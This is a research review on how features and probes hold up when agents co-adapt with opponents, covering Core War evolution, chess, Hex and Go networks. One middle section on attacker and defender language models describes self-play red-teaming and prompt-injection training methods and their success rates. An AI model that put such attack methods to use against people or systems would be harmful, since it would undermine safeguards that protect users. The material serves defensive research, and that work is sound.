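GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, writes and edits the warriors. In each round, the method searches for a warrior that does well against the champions of earlier rounds, whose code stays fixed. The search keeps a grid of warriors sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. It repeatedly picks a warrior, asks the model to change it, tests the new version in battles, and stores it if it is the best so far in its cell. An unusual warrior can therefore survive even if a more conventional one in another cell would beat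 it. When Kumar and colleagues merged all the cells into one, the search found weaker warriors.

The first experiment evolved a warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 96.3% of these programs, but a single warrior did so with only 27.9% on average. Most had learned to handle one particular opponent.

They then ran the method over many rounds in 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written program. They varied the history length, which is the number of recent champions that a new warrior had to face. Increasing it from 1 to 10 cut the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77%. Some of the cycles were probably noise, because any higher score counted as a win and each result was an average of only 20 battles from random starting positions. But noise affects long and short histories alike, so it probably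 doesn't explain such a large fall.

At every history length, including 1, the champions also got better on average against a test set of 317 human-written warriors, so runs with many cycles could still improve overall. You would expect this if Core War, unlike the disc game, rewards general skill as well as knowledge of a particular opponent. A researcher who finds cycles among checkpoints therefore can't conclude that the agents have stopped improving.

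To measure convergence, Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the test warriors. These lists became more similar across the 96 runs as the rounds went on. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from one round to the next. The method partly guarantees this second result when the history is long, because each new champion is a smaller share of the opposition, but it does not guarantee that separate runs become alike.

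The convergence was weak and showed up only when Kumar and colleagues pooled many runs. Their fitted curves imply that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Meanwhile, the variety in the warriors' source code stayed about the same.

### Similar behaviour from different code

If agents from separate runs arrive at similar play by different means, a circuit found in one agent may not exist in another, even if their games are indistinguishable. More direct evidence comes from the pairs of networks whose behaviour converged while their internal representations stayed different. Digital Red Queen adds an example where the pressure came from opponents.

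It is only an analogy for what happens inside networks, though. Kumar and colleagues compared programs by text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text and that are usually similar for similar texts. Two warriors might carry out the same procedure but have different embeddings because their labels, comments or order of instructions differ. Changing one instruction can also ruin a warrior while hardly changing its text. The steady variety in the embeddings therefore doesn't show that the warriors worked in equally varied ways.

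Some of the variety may also come from the starting programs. Each run began with a different one, and later searches built on earlier champions, so differences in the original code could persist. Neural networks that start from different random weights may also keep their initial differences, but training makes small adjustments to all their weights, whereas the language model edits or rewrites pieces of a program.

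The comparison is also between separate lineages at the same round, whereas a frozen probe has to keep working on one lineage as it changes. Champions within one run might reuse much of the same code for many rounds, even if they never come to resemble the champions of another run. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that a circuit found in one agent exists in another, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a circuit lasts in a single agent.

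Kumar and colleagues fit a linear probe to the embeddings to predict what share of the human-written warriors a program would beat or draw with. It explained about 46% of the variation on held-out programs. But the probe used a separate model's representation of the code, not the internals of anything that was learning to play. Even in this setting, testing a frozen probe would require fitting it to early warriors only.

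### Attackers and defenders

AI companies also train language models against each other to make them safer. An attacker model tries to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to resist. Some attacks are direct requests for harmful help. Others are prompt injections, which hide an outsider's instructions in material the defender reads, such as a web page or email.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and an automatic judge decides which role gets the reward. About half of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

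Training only one side gave narrower results than self-play. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did worse than the self-play defender on other attacks. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. Both trained models also received the same kind of additional chat training.

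Liu and colleagues also proved that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe response scores less. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's average below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

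The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium instead of cycling. "Safe" means only that the judge gives an acceptable score. The actual training also isn't exactly the zero-sum game in the proof, because it adds rewards that both sides can earn at once, such as one for following the required format.

The attacker and defender share the same weights, so what the model learns as an attacker can change how it represents requests as a defender. Researchers using a probe to monitor the defender would have to check the probe after updates from either role.

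Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (2026), using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent GPT-5 models. The attacker can try a prompt injection on the defender, see what happens, and revise it before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version works and follows the rules, and the defender earns one if it resists the injection and completes its original task.

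Wallace and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to study the method. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker used simple strategies early in training and more complex ones later. Either an arms race or a cycle could produce these dips, so the team also tested attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints from other points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, against both old and new defenders. This is good evidence that the attackers made historical progress, but only on one type of task, in which the defender must give some instructions priority over others. It doesn't rule out that attackers returned to individual strategies, because a strong attacker could reuse an old one alongside its new ones.

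In early runs with a single defender, attackers often relied on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained against many defenders of different strengths. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took attacks that had worked on one and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

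An attacker like this can change its strategy in response to its opponent's replies, even while its weights stay fixed. If a feature is active when the attacker faces one defender but inactive when it faces another, the feature may still be intact, and the second defender's replies may not have triggered it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and had used earlier versions of the attacker to train each main model since GPT-5.2, so the two sides also adapt from one product generation to the next. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, but GPT-5.6 had already trained against this attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so a new attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6 would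 be a harder test of global progress.

### Freezing one side at a time

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) separated the two sides' contributions more directly. In each of ten rounds of their method, CoDeL, a search program looks for prompt injections that still work on the defender, and the defender then trains on them. They ran this with both sides adapting, with the attacks fixed, and with the defender fixed.

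| Which side adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

In the final evaluation on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the defender whose attackers had kept adapting and 9.7% of the time against the defender that had faced fixed attacks. The fixed attacks were weak, and by the end of training their success rate against the second defender was 0%. Most of that defender's improvement came in the first three rounds, after which it had little left to learn from the same attacks.

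The jointly trained defender also did well against two sets of attacks that adapt to whichever defence they face. In one set, 8.1% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 18.9% against the best of the three other defences tested.

The fall from 29.4% to 3.2% is harder to interpret. The defender may have become robust, or the search may have stopped producing new kinds of attack, as in disengagement. The run with a fixed defender shows that the search can find better attacks, but it may not be able to when the defender keeps changing. It would help to test attacks from every round against the defender from every round, in a grid like Cliff and Miller's. If early attacks started working again on late defenders, that would be a sign of forgetting, which the success rate of the newest attacks could hide.

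CoDeL's attacker is also not trained during the experiment. A language model with fixed weights proposes the attacks, and a search tree records which ones worked. The attacker adapts through that record, while the defender's weights change every round.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Digital Red Queen, Self-RedTeam or GPT-Red examined features or circuits inside the adapting agents. CoDeL's design would suit such an experiment. Researchers could run the frozen-probe test on the defender after every round, both when the attacker adapts and when it doesn't. The defender's weights change in both cases, so the probe may get worse in both. If it got worse faster against an adapting attacker, that would suggest that the attacker's adaptation causes additional drift. The researchers would also have to compare defenders whose weights had changed by similar amounts, because a defender that already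 resists every attack may change little with further training.

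## Probing game-playing networks during self-play

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and predicts how the game will end. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore promising lines of play and pick a move. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search better.

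*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines which human chess concepts a probe could find in such a network, in which layers, and from what point in a million training steps. Every 1,000 steps, the latest version of the network began playing both sides of the games, so the opponent improved about as fast as the player.

### Chess concepts at every layer

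A concept in this study is any function that turns a chess position into a number. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. Others come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety, threats and the overall score of a position. McGrath and colleagues used 93 of Stockfish's scores and wrote 116 concepts of their own.

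The main body of the network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe

g(z) = w·z + b,

where *z* is the layer's list of activations and *w* gives each activation a weight. The fitting procedure minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to get by with a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability.

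McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0.

Every checkpoint received the same positions, so only changes in the network's weights could change a probe's score. The researchers also fitted probes to the raw input, to the untrained network and to random labels, to check that the scores reflected what the network had learned and not what the probes could learn on their own.

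### A surge, then some declines

For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes after ten layers could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. The match was close, but the typical error was still up to half as large as the spread of Stockfish's scores. This r² levelled off at around 128,000 steps.

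The network's play changed over the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to White's most popular first move rose from 20% to 80%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at games between checkpoints before seeing any of the other results. He thought that the 16,000-step version lost because it misjudged the value of pieces in complicated positions, and that between 32,000 and 64,000 steps the network mainly improved its understanding of king safety.

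A separate analysis by McGrath and colleagues gave similar results. They predicted the network's own evaluation of each position from a few Stockfish concepts and tracked how the best-fitting weights changed during training. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. These are correlations, but they suggest that a concept's importance to the network can change while its definition stays the same.

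After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's deeper layers. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations first matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely, then less closely. The network may compute these quantities early, use them and discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

AlphaZero may also have stopped agreeing with Stockfish. A probe could read the plain piece counts at every layer throughout training, but Stockfish's material score also adjusts for where the pieces stand. AlphaZero could have kept track of the pieces while coming to value them differently. The probe's score would then have fallen because Stockfish's values no longer matched the network's, and anyone monitoring the probe could mistake this for lost knowledge.

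The probe for the overall score made one kind of large error that supports this worry. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search keeps going until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of these captures itself. At least in these positions, the probe labelled "Stockfish score" was therefore picking up something slightly different from that score.

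### Similar concepts, different openings

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run that started from different random weights. The plots matched those from the first run, so the order and layers in which concepts appeared were probably not accidents of one run, although two runs with the same architecture and training settings are a small sample.

The runs agreed less about which moves to play. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, White's third move brings a bishop out to b5. Black often answers by developing a knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) or by attacking the bishop with a pawn on a6. After a million steps, four runs gave these two replies the following probabilities:

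| Run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| B | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| C | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| D | 7.7% | 85.8% |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major theoretical difference between the replies. When the game doesn't favour either one, each training run seems to settle on a reply for reasons specific to that run. A researcher who had studied only one of the four networks could therefore find much the same concepts in the others but wrongly predict what two of them would play.

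### What refitting leaves open

In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues state that they trained new regression weights "in every case". Because the probes were refitted, the results show that many concepts stayed decodable as the player and its opponent improved together, but not that any concept kept the same direction.

Settling this requires running the earlier checkpoint's probe on the later checkpoint's activations. Comparing the weights of successive probes isn't enough, because many of the 16,384 activations probably carry overlapping information, and the penalty makes the probe use only some of them. The probe might use one activation at one checkpoint and a near-duplicate at the next, even if the network had barely changed.

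AlphaZero's design gives reasons to expect some stability. Each activation belongs to a particular square of the board, and each layer adds its result to its input, which encourages information about a square to stay at that square. But each square has 256 activations, and nothing in the design stops training from changing which of them encode a concept.

The training schedule could also make the network look more stable. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell to a tenth of its value at 100,000 steps and by the same factor three more times. The score for the Stockfish probe levelled off soon after the first cut. Late checkpoints may resemble each other partly because the weights were barely changing by then, which wouldn't be true of agents whose learning rate stays high.

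Testing probes only on human games might also miss kinds of activations that occur when AlphaZero plays itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations that AlphaZero's network produced on human games and on its own games, using 17,184 positions to count how many independent directions the activations covered. In the last layer of the network's main body and in a layer that helps choose moves, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered more directions, even though the positions themselves covered fewer.

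### Hex players act before the probes notice

Chess probes show what information is available, but not whether the agent can use it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to connect availability with use in Hex, a game in which players take turns filling cells, each trying to build a chain across the board. They studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board.

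One of the nine concepts Lovering and colleagues studied was the bridge. Two pieces form a bridge if either of two empty cells could connect them, so that when the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and fitted a probe to each layer. They then scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, fitted new probes and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from that of the originals. This control corrects for accuracy that a probe could achieve by learning patterns from meaningless boards.

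They also set up 100 boards per concept to test the agent's play. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, but in about a quarter of the tests for "dead" cells, which can't affect the result, it still wasted moves on them.

For most concepts, play started to improve before probe accuracy did. The agent also passed the tests with search before the network passed them alone. Lovering and colleagues think the search found how to use the patterns and the network learned them as it trained to imitate the search. They didn't alter the activations to see whether play changed, so they could not show that the agent used the representations the probes had found. But if play typically improves before probe accuracy, a probe would give poor early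 warning of a new ability, at least in an agent that combines a network with search.

The best layer to probe also depended on the situation. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when completing it would win immediately, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later. A monitor attached to one layer could therefore lose accuracy towards the end of a game, even if the agent isn't trained any further.

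### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a strong open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its network looks ahead to future moves even with the search switched off. Because this question is about a circuit, they intervened on the network as well as probing it.

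They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The third move of each solution is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. Leela has separate activations for each square, so they could replace those on the third move's destination square with activations from a slightly altered position. In one layer, this reduced the odds of the correct *first* move by enough, on average, to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Changing the activations on most other squares had much less effect.

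They traced part of this to a single attention head, a component that moves information between squares. This head often moved information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

The study covers only one finished network, which didn't learn from its own games because its developers trained it to imitate an earlier model's searches. The results show that a look-ahead circuit can exist, but not when one appears in self-play or whether the same head keeps the same role.

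Even in this fixed network, the circuit's importance varies with the position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped puzzles by which of the first three moves landed on the same square. The attention head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually by capturing the piece, and the third move landed on a different square. It mattered less for other patterns, and when all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move but could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

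The original measurement therefore depends on the choice of puzzles. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, but in only 47% of the collection they started from. If, as a simplification, the head had a constant effect in these same-square puzzles and none in the rest, its average effect would be 43% lower in the full collection than in the selected puzzles, even though the network was the same. Opponents that learned to decline sacrifices could shift the mix of positions in the same way.

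Leela's look-ahead circuit can also work without determining the final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each of Leela's layers through the part of the network that chooses moves. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer's activations produced the correct move, but the network's final output was a different one. Some of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate within a couple of moves. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead circuit behaved much as usual.

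They suspected that the late layers favoured safe play over sacrifices. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play was at least part of the cause.

But puzzles are full of positions where a sacrifice wins, so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues think that such positions almost never came up in Leela's training, where a cautious habit may have helped. An opponent that learned to create them could exploit that habit, much as opponents trained to beat the Go program KataGo look for positions it handles badly. The look-ahead circuit would still pass every test, but it would no longer be a good guide to how well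 the network plays.

### Passing a concept to another network

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. For a given position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with a line it rejected. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few active entries as possible, such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines.

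Many vectors could meet this condition without meaning much, so they kept only the teachable ones. They collected positions that exemplified a vector and trained another AI agent, which didn't know the concept, on the moves AlphaZero would play there. A useful concept should help the student improve faster on similar positions, while a random vector should not. After also filtering the concepts for novelty, they showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

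An earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero would be a natural student. Success would show that it could learn the idea from examples, but not that the two checkpoints shared a direction, because the student gets only positions and moves from the teacher and may store what it learns differently. The grandmasters also learned something from AlphaZero without having any of its activations. To test whether the checkpoints share a direction, researchers would have to add the teacher's vector to the student's activations and see whether the student started to choose the same plans.

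The same caution applies to populations of agents trained together. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) describes many agents trained together on Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent received only the pixels on its screen and the game score, and each developed its own internal reward. The paper reports that the agents' representations encoded high-level knowledge of the game. This is more impressive than finding piece counts in a chess network, because nobody gave the agents a description of the game's state. However, several agents can encode the same fact, such as who has the flag, along different directions.

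### A small comparison of fixed and learning opponents

*From static to adaptive* (2025) comes closer to testing how a changing opponent affects a network, by comparing agents trained against a fixed opponent with agents whose opponents also learned. Two teams of simulated spacecraft compete for a landing pad, and each craft has its own network with two layers of 64 units. All the agents had the same kind of basic training before the two conditions diverged.

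The study reports that learning opponents led to more varied tactics and better-organised representations. The evidence about representations is very weak. Two-dimensional maps of the activations showed tidier clusters for the agents with learning opponents. The study also measured how well the best single unit's activation predicted whether one craft was near another or near the pad. Across three such tests, the AUC for agents with learning and fixed opponents differed by less than 0.05, and in one test the agent with the fixed opponent scored slightly higher.

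The study compares one final team of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain gaps of this size. The teams also flew different routes, so their activations came from different situations. Every network received the positions of all the craft, so the input already contained information about distance. The write-up also reports the same team's improvement inconsistently, as "over 1,100%" in one place and 11,000% in another. The study doesn't follow a frozen probe through training, and it should carry almost no weight in deciding whether features survive co-adaptation. Its design would be worth repeating with many runs and a shared set of test positions.

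### Facts about the board and facts about the opponent

The best argument for stability is that the rules of chess never change. Whether a king is in check depends only on the position, so a label that was correct at the start of training is still correct a million steps later. Any agent that plays well also has a lasting reason to track it. Nearly all of McGrath and colleagues' concepts depend only on the position, apart from a few that record whether the next move in the human game was a capture on a particular square. Even their probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate is about what the opponent could do, regardless of what this particular opponent is likely to do.

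An attack's chances of success can depend on the opponent as well as the position. Kramnik thought that the 32,000-step version of AlphaZero underestimated the attacks of the 64,000-step version, but the 128,000-step version could sometimes accept the pieces that the 64,000-step version sacrificed, defend, and win. A probe for whether an attack will succeed would therefore need new labels when the opponent changed, even if the network's representations stayed the same.

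The network's prediction of who will win falls in between. Every chess position has a fixed result under perfect play, but AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, so its predictions partly reflected how well it could attack and defend at the time.

Fixed rules therefore do more to keep a concept's meaning stable than to keep the direction that represents it stable. In the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues compared the vectors that the agent's first layer used for each cell. Late in training, the most similar vectors belonged to neighbouring cells, as on the real board, though this match then weakened slightly. Rotating all the vectors together would leave these similarities unchanged, so the network could keep the same map of the board while every probe fitted to the old coordinates stopped working.

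Chess may also be an unusually favourable case. If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, strong players have less room to cycle between styles, so facts about particular opponents matter less at high skill levels. An agent that plays only its latest self also has little need to tell opponents apart. In games with hidden information or several distinct opponents, more of what an agent has to represent may concern the other players.

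Hex would be a practical game for testing this, because the agents are public and all of Lovering and colleagues' experiments took about 24 hours of computing on a graphics card. Researchers could run the frozen-probe test on a probe for the bridge. On the same boards, they could fit a second probe to predict whether the opponent would defend its bridge correctly, which early opponents often fail to do and later ones learn. They could then score the second probe on both its original labels and new labels from the current opponent. If it kept working on the old labels but failed on the new ones, the opponent's play would have changed the correct answers while the network's encoding stayed the same. If the bridge probe also failed, the direction it reads would have shifted even though the rules of the game were fixed.

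## Go networks and opponents trained to beat them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to control more of the board. The open-source program KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned chess, and plays far better than any human. Yet researchers trained a much weaker program that beats it almost every time. They then looked inside KataGo's network for signs of the weakness. KataGo's developer tried to repair it, but new opponents beat the repaired versions. Because the two sides took turns learning, this was a slow form of co-adaptation.

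In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the first of these opponents, which they call adversaries. The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

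KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits, roughly how many positions its search examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

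The adversary beats KataGo, but it is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few such cycles among the strongest strategies, but a strong player can evidently still lose to a weak one that has trained to exploit it.

### A ring of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. Most groups branch like a tree, but a cyclic group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. "Cyclic" refers to this shape, not to strategies that cycle during training.

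The adversary first places a few stones that look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, this took more than 100 moves. Until nearly the end, KataGo could have escaped with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

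David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network assesses a group by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. This works on a branching group, but in a ring the information can keep travelling around, so the network counts the same liberties again and overestimates the group's safety. In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. The simple method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so self-play would provide little pressure to learn a better one.

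### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the mistake in KataGo's activations. The version they studied, from June 2022, had 40 main blocks of layers. Each layer they examined had 256 channels, each a grid with one activation for every point on the board.

Researchers compared positions that contained a ring of stones with nearly identical positions in which they had broken the ring, usually by changing the colour of one or two stones. They chose changes that kept the best move and the safety of every group the same and barely altered the score. In two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

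At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels differed more faintly in a third pair, where the ring was in no danger, and showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards.

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same board, with an intact ring, to the old network and to a later checkpoint that had trained on cyclic positions. The same channels stood out as in the first comparison. Retraining had changed their activity in much the same way as breaking the ring did in the old network. At these channels, at least, the retrained network responded to a ring more as if it were an ordinary group.

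Ordinary training would also have changed the network somewhat, so the researchers compared nine checkpoints. The two that had trained on cyclic positions differed much more from the June 2022 checkpoint than the other six did, especially from about layer 21 onwards. Ordinary training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

The evidence is still correlational. Wang and colleagues changed the stones and the training, but they didn't change the channels' activity to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. They also point out that the channels may not be the root cause, because differences between the networks appear in earlier layers.

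Their control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that M4 and K15 carry something like the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the ring changed that estimate, and retraining probably did too, so the channels would stand out in both comparisons even if they had nothing specific to do with rings. Comparing two boards without rings that the network evaluates very differently would be one way to check. Patching the two channels from the broken-ring board into the run on the intact ring would be a stronger test.

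### Repairs and renewed attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started about 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of its games, even when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but its win rate against the network it first trained against fell from 97% to 56%.

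In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that won 65% of games against a newer KataGo network, from December 2023, at 4,096 visits. The adversary nearly always made the same shape inside the ring, possibly because the repairs had left fewer shapes that worked. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, and the adversary won 3% of games against the May 2024 network.

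Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, and its additional training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the May 2024 network, or 9% with all the earlier training included.

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own nine rounds of defence and attack, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained a new adversary against the updated network. The final network lost only a small percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It also kept beating those from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included the old games, which served much like an opponent archive.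 But the ninth adversary, which it hadn't trained against, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

| Network | Known attack wins | New attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5.9% (no search) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | A few per cent | 42% (65,536 visits) |

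In the first two rows, the known attack is the original adversary. In the third row, it is the adversary that beat the December 2023 network, and in the fourth, it is the adversaries from earlier rounds.

The defences did give some protection. Two further adversaries, trained against the final network without access to the earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training the successful adversaries over the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing power as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust network, but collecting the attacks takes most of the computing power.

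One adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings. It got the network to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped the network from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu reported that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same under different versions of the rule. An analysis of how the network handles rings would not have revealed this mistake.

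### The same mistake in another architecture

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so most of their layers combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suspected that this design and the rarity of rings in self-play together caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The transformer learned through self-play and reached roughly the level of top human professionals.

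The transformer made the same mistake. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary that had adapted to it. On one small board where Black was ahead, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7%.

The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolutions or on a particular channel at a particular layer. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. That test used games from the original adversary, so it doesn't show how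 the hybrid would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

These results are dated, because the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked came out in May 2024. In September 2026, according to KataGo's training site, training was going well with new transformer models. Nobody seems to have published a cyclic attack on these models, or a test showing that they resist one. An undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among what Go programs still struggle with.

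### Where the weakness was and whether it was gone

The layer-26 result is some evidence that the location of a weakness can stay informative after retraining. The channels that responded to rings in the old network also changed most visibly when the network trained on rings. But this covers only one round of retraining, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeating the analysis on the networks that later adversaries beat.

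Repeating it on KataGo's official versions would be difficult. The May 2023 network had 60 blocks, and the December 2023 and May 2024 networks had 18 blocks of a different design, so these networks have no direct counterparts to M4 and K15. Researchers would have to search for similar channels in each one.

The networks from the nine-round experiment are much better suited to this. They have the same architecture as the June 2022 network and descend directly from it. The nine rounds of defence added only 256 million training steps in total, about a quarter of the number between the two checkpoints Wang and colleagues compared. M4 and K15 would therefore probably still be recognisable. Tseng and colleagues report win rates and analyses of the games, but no activations.

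An especially useful test would measure how the two channels respond to new kinds of ring after the network has learned to handle the old ones. If they still reacted as they did in the original network, researchers might be able to detect an incomplete repair without training another adversary. But researchers would be misled into thinking the repair had worked if the channels looked normal while the network kept losing.

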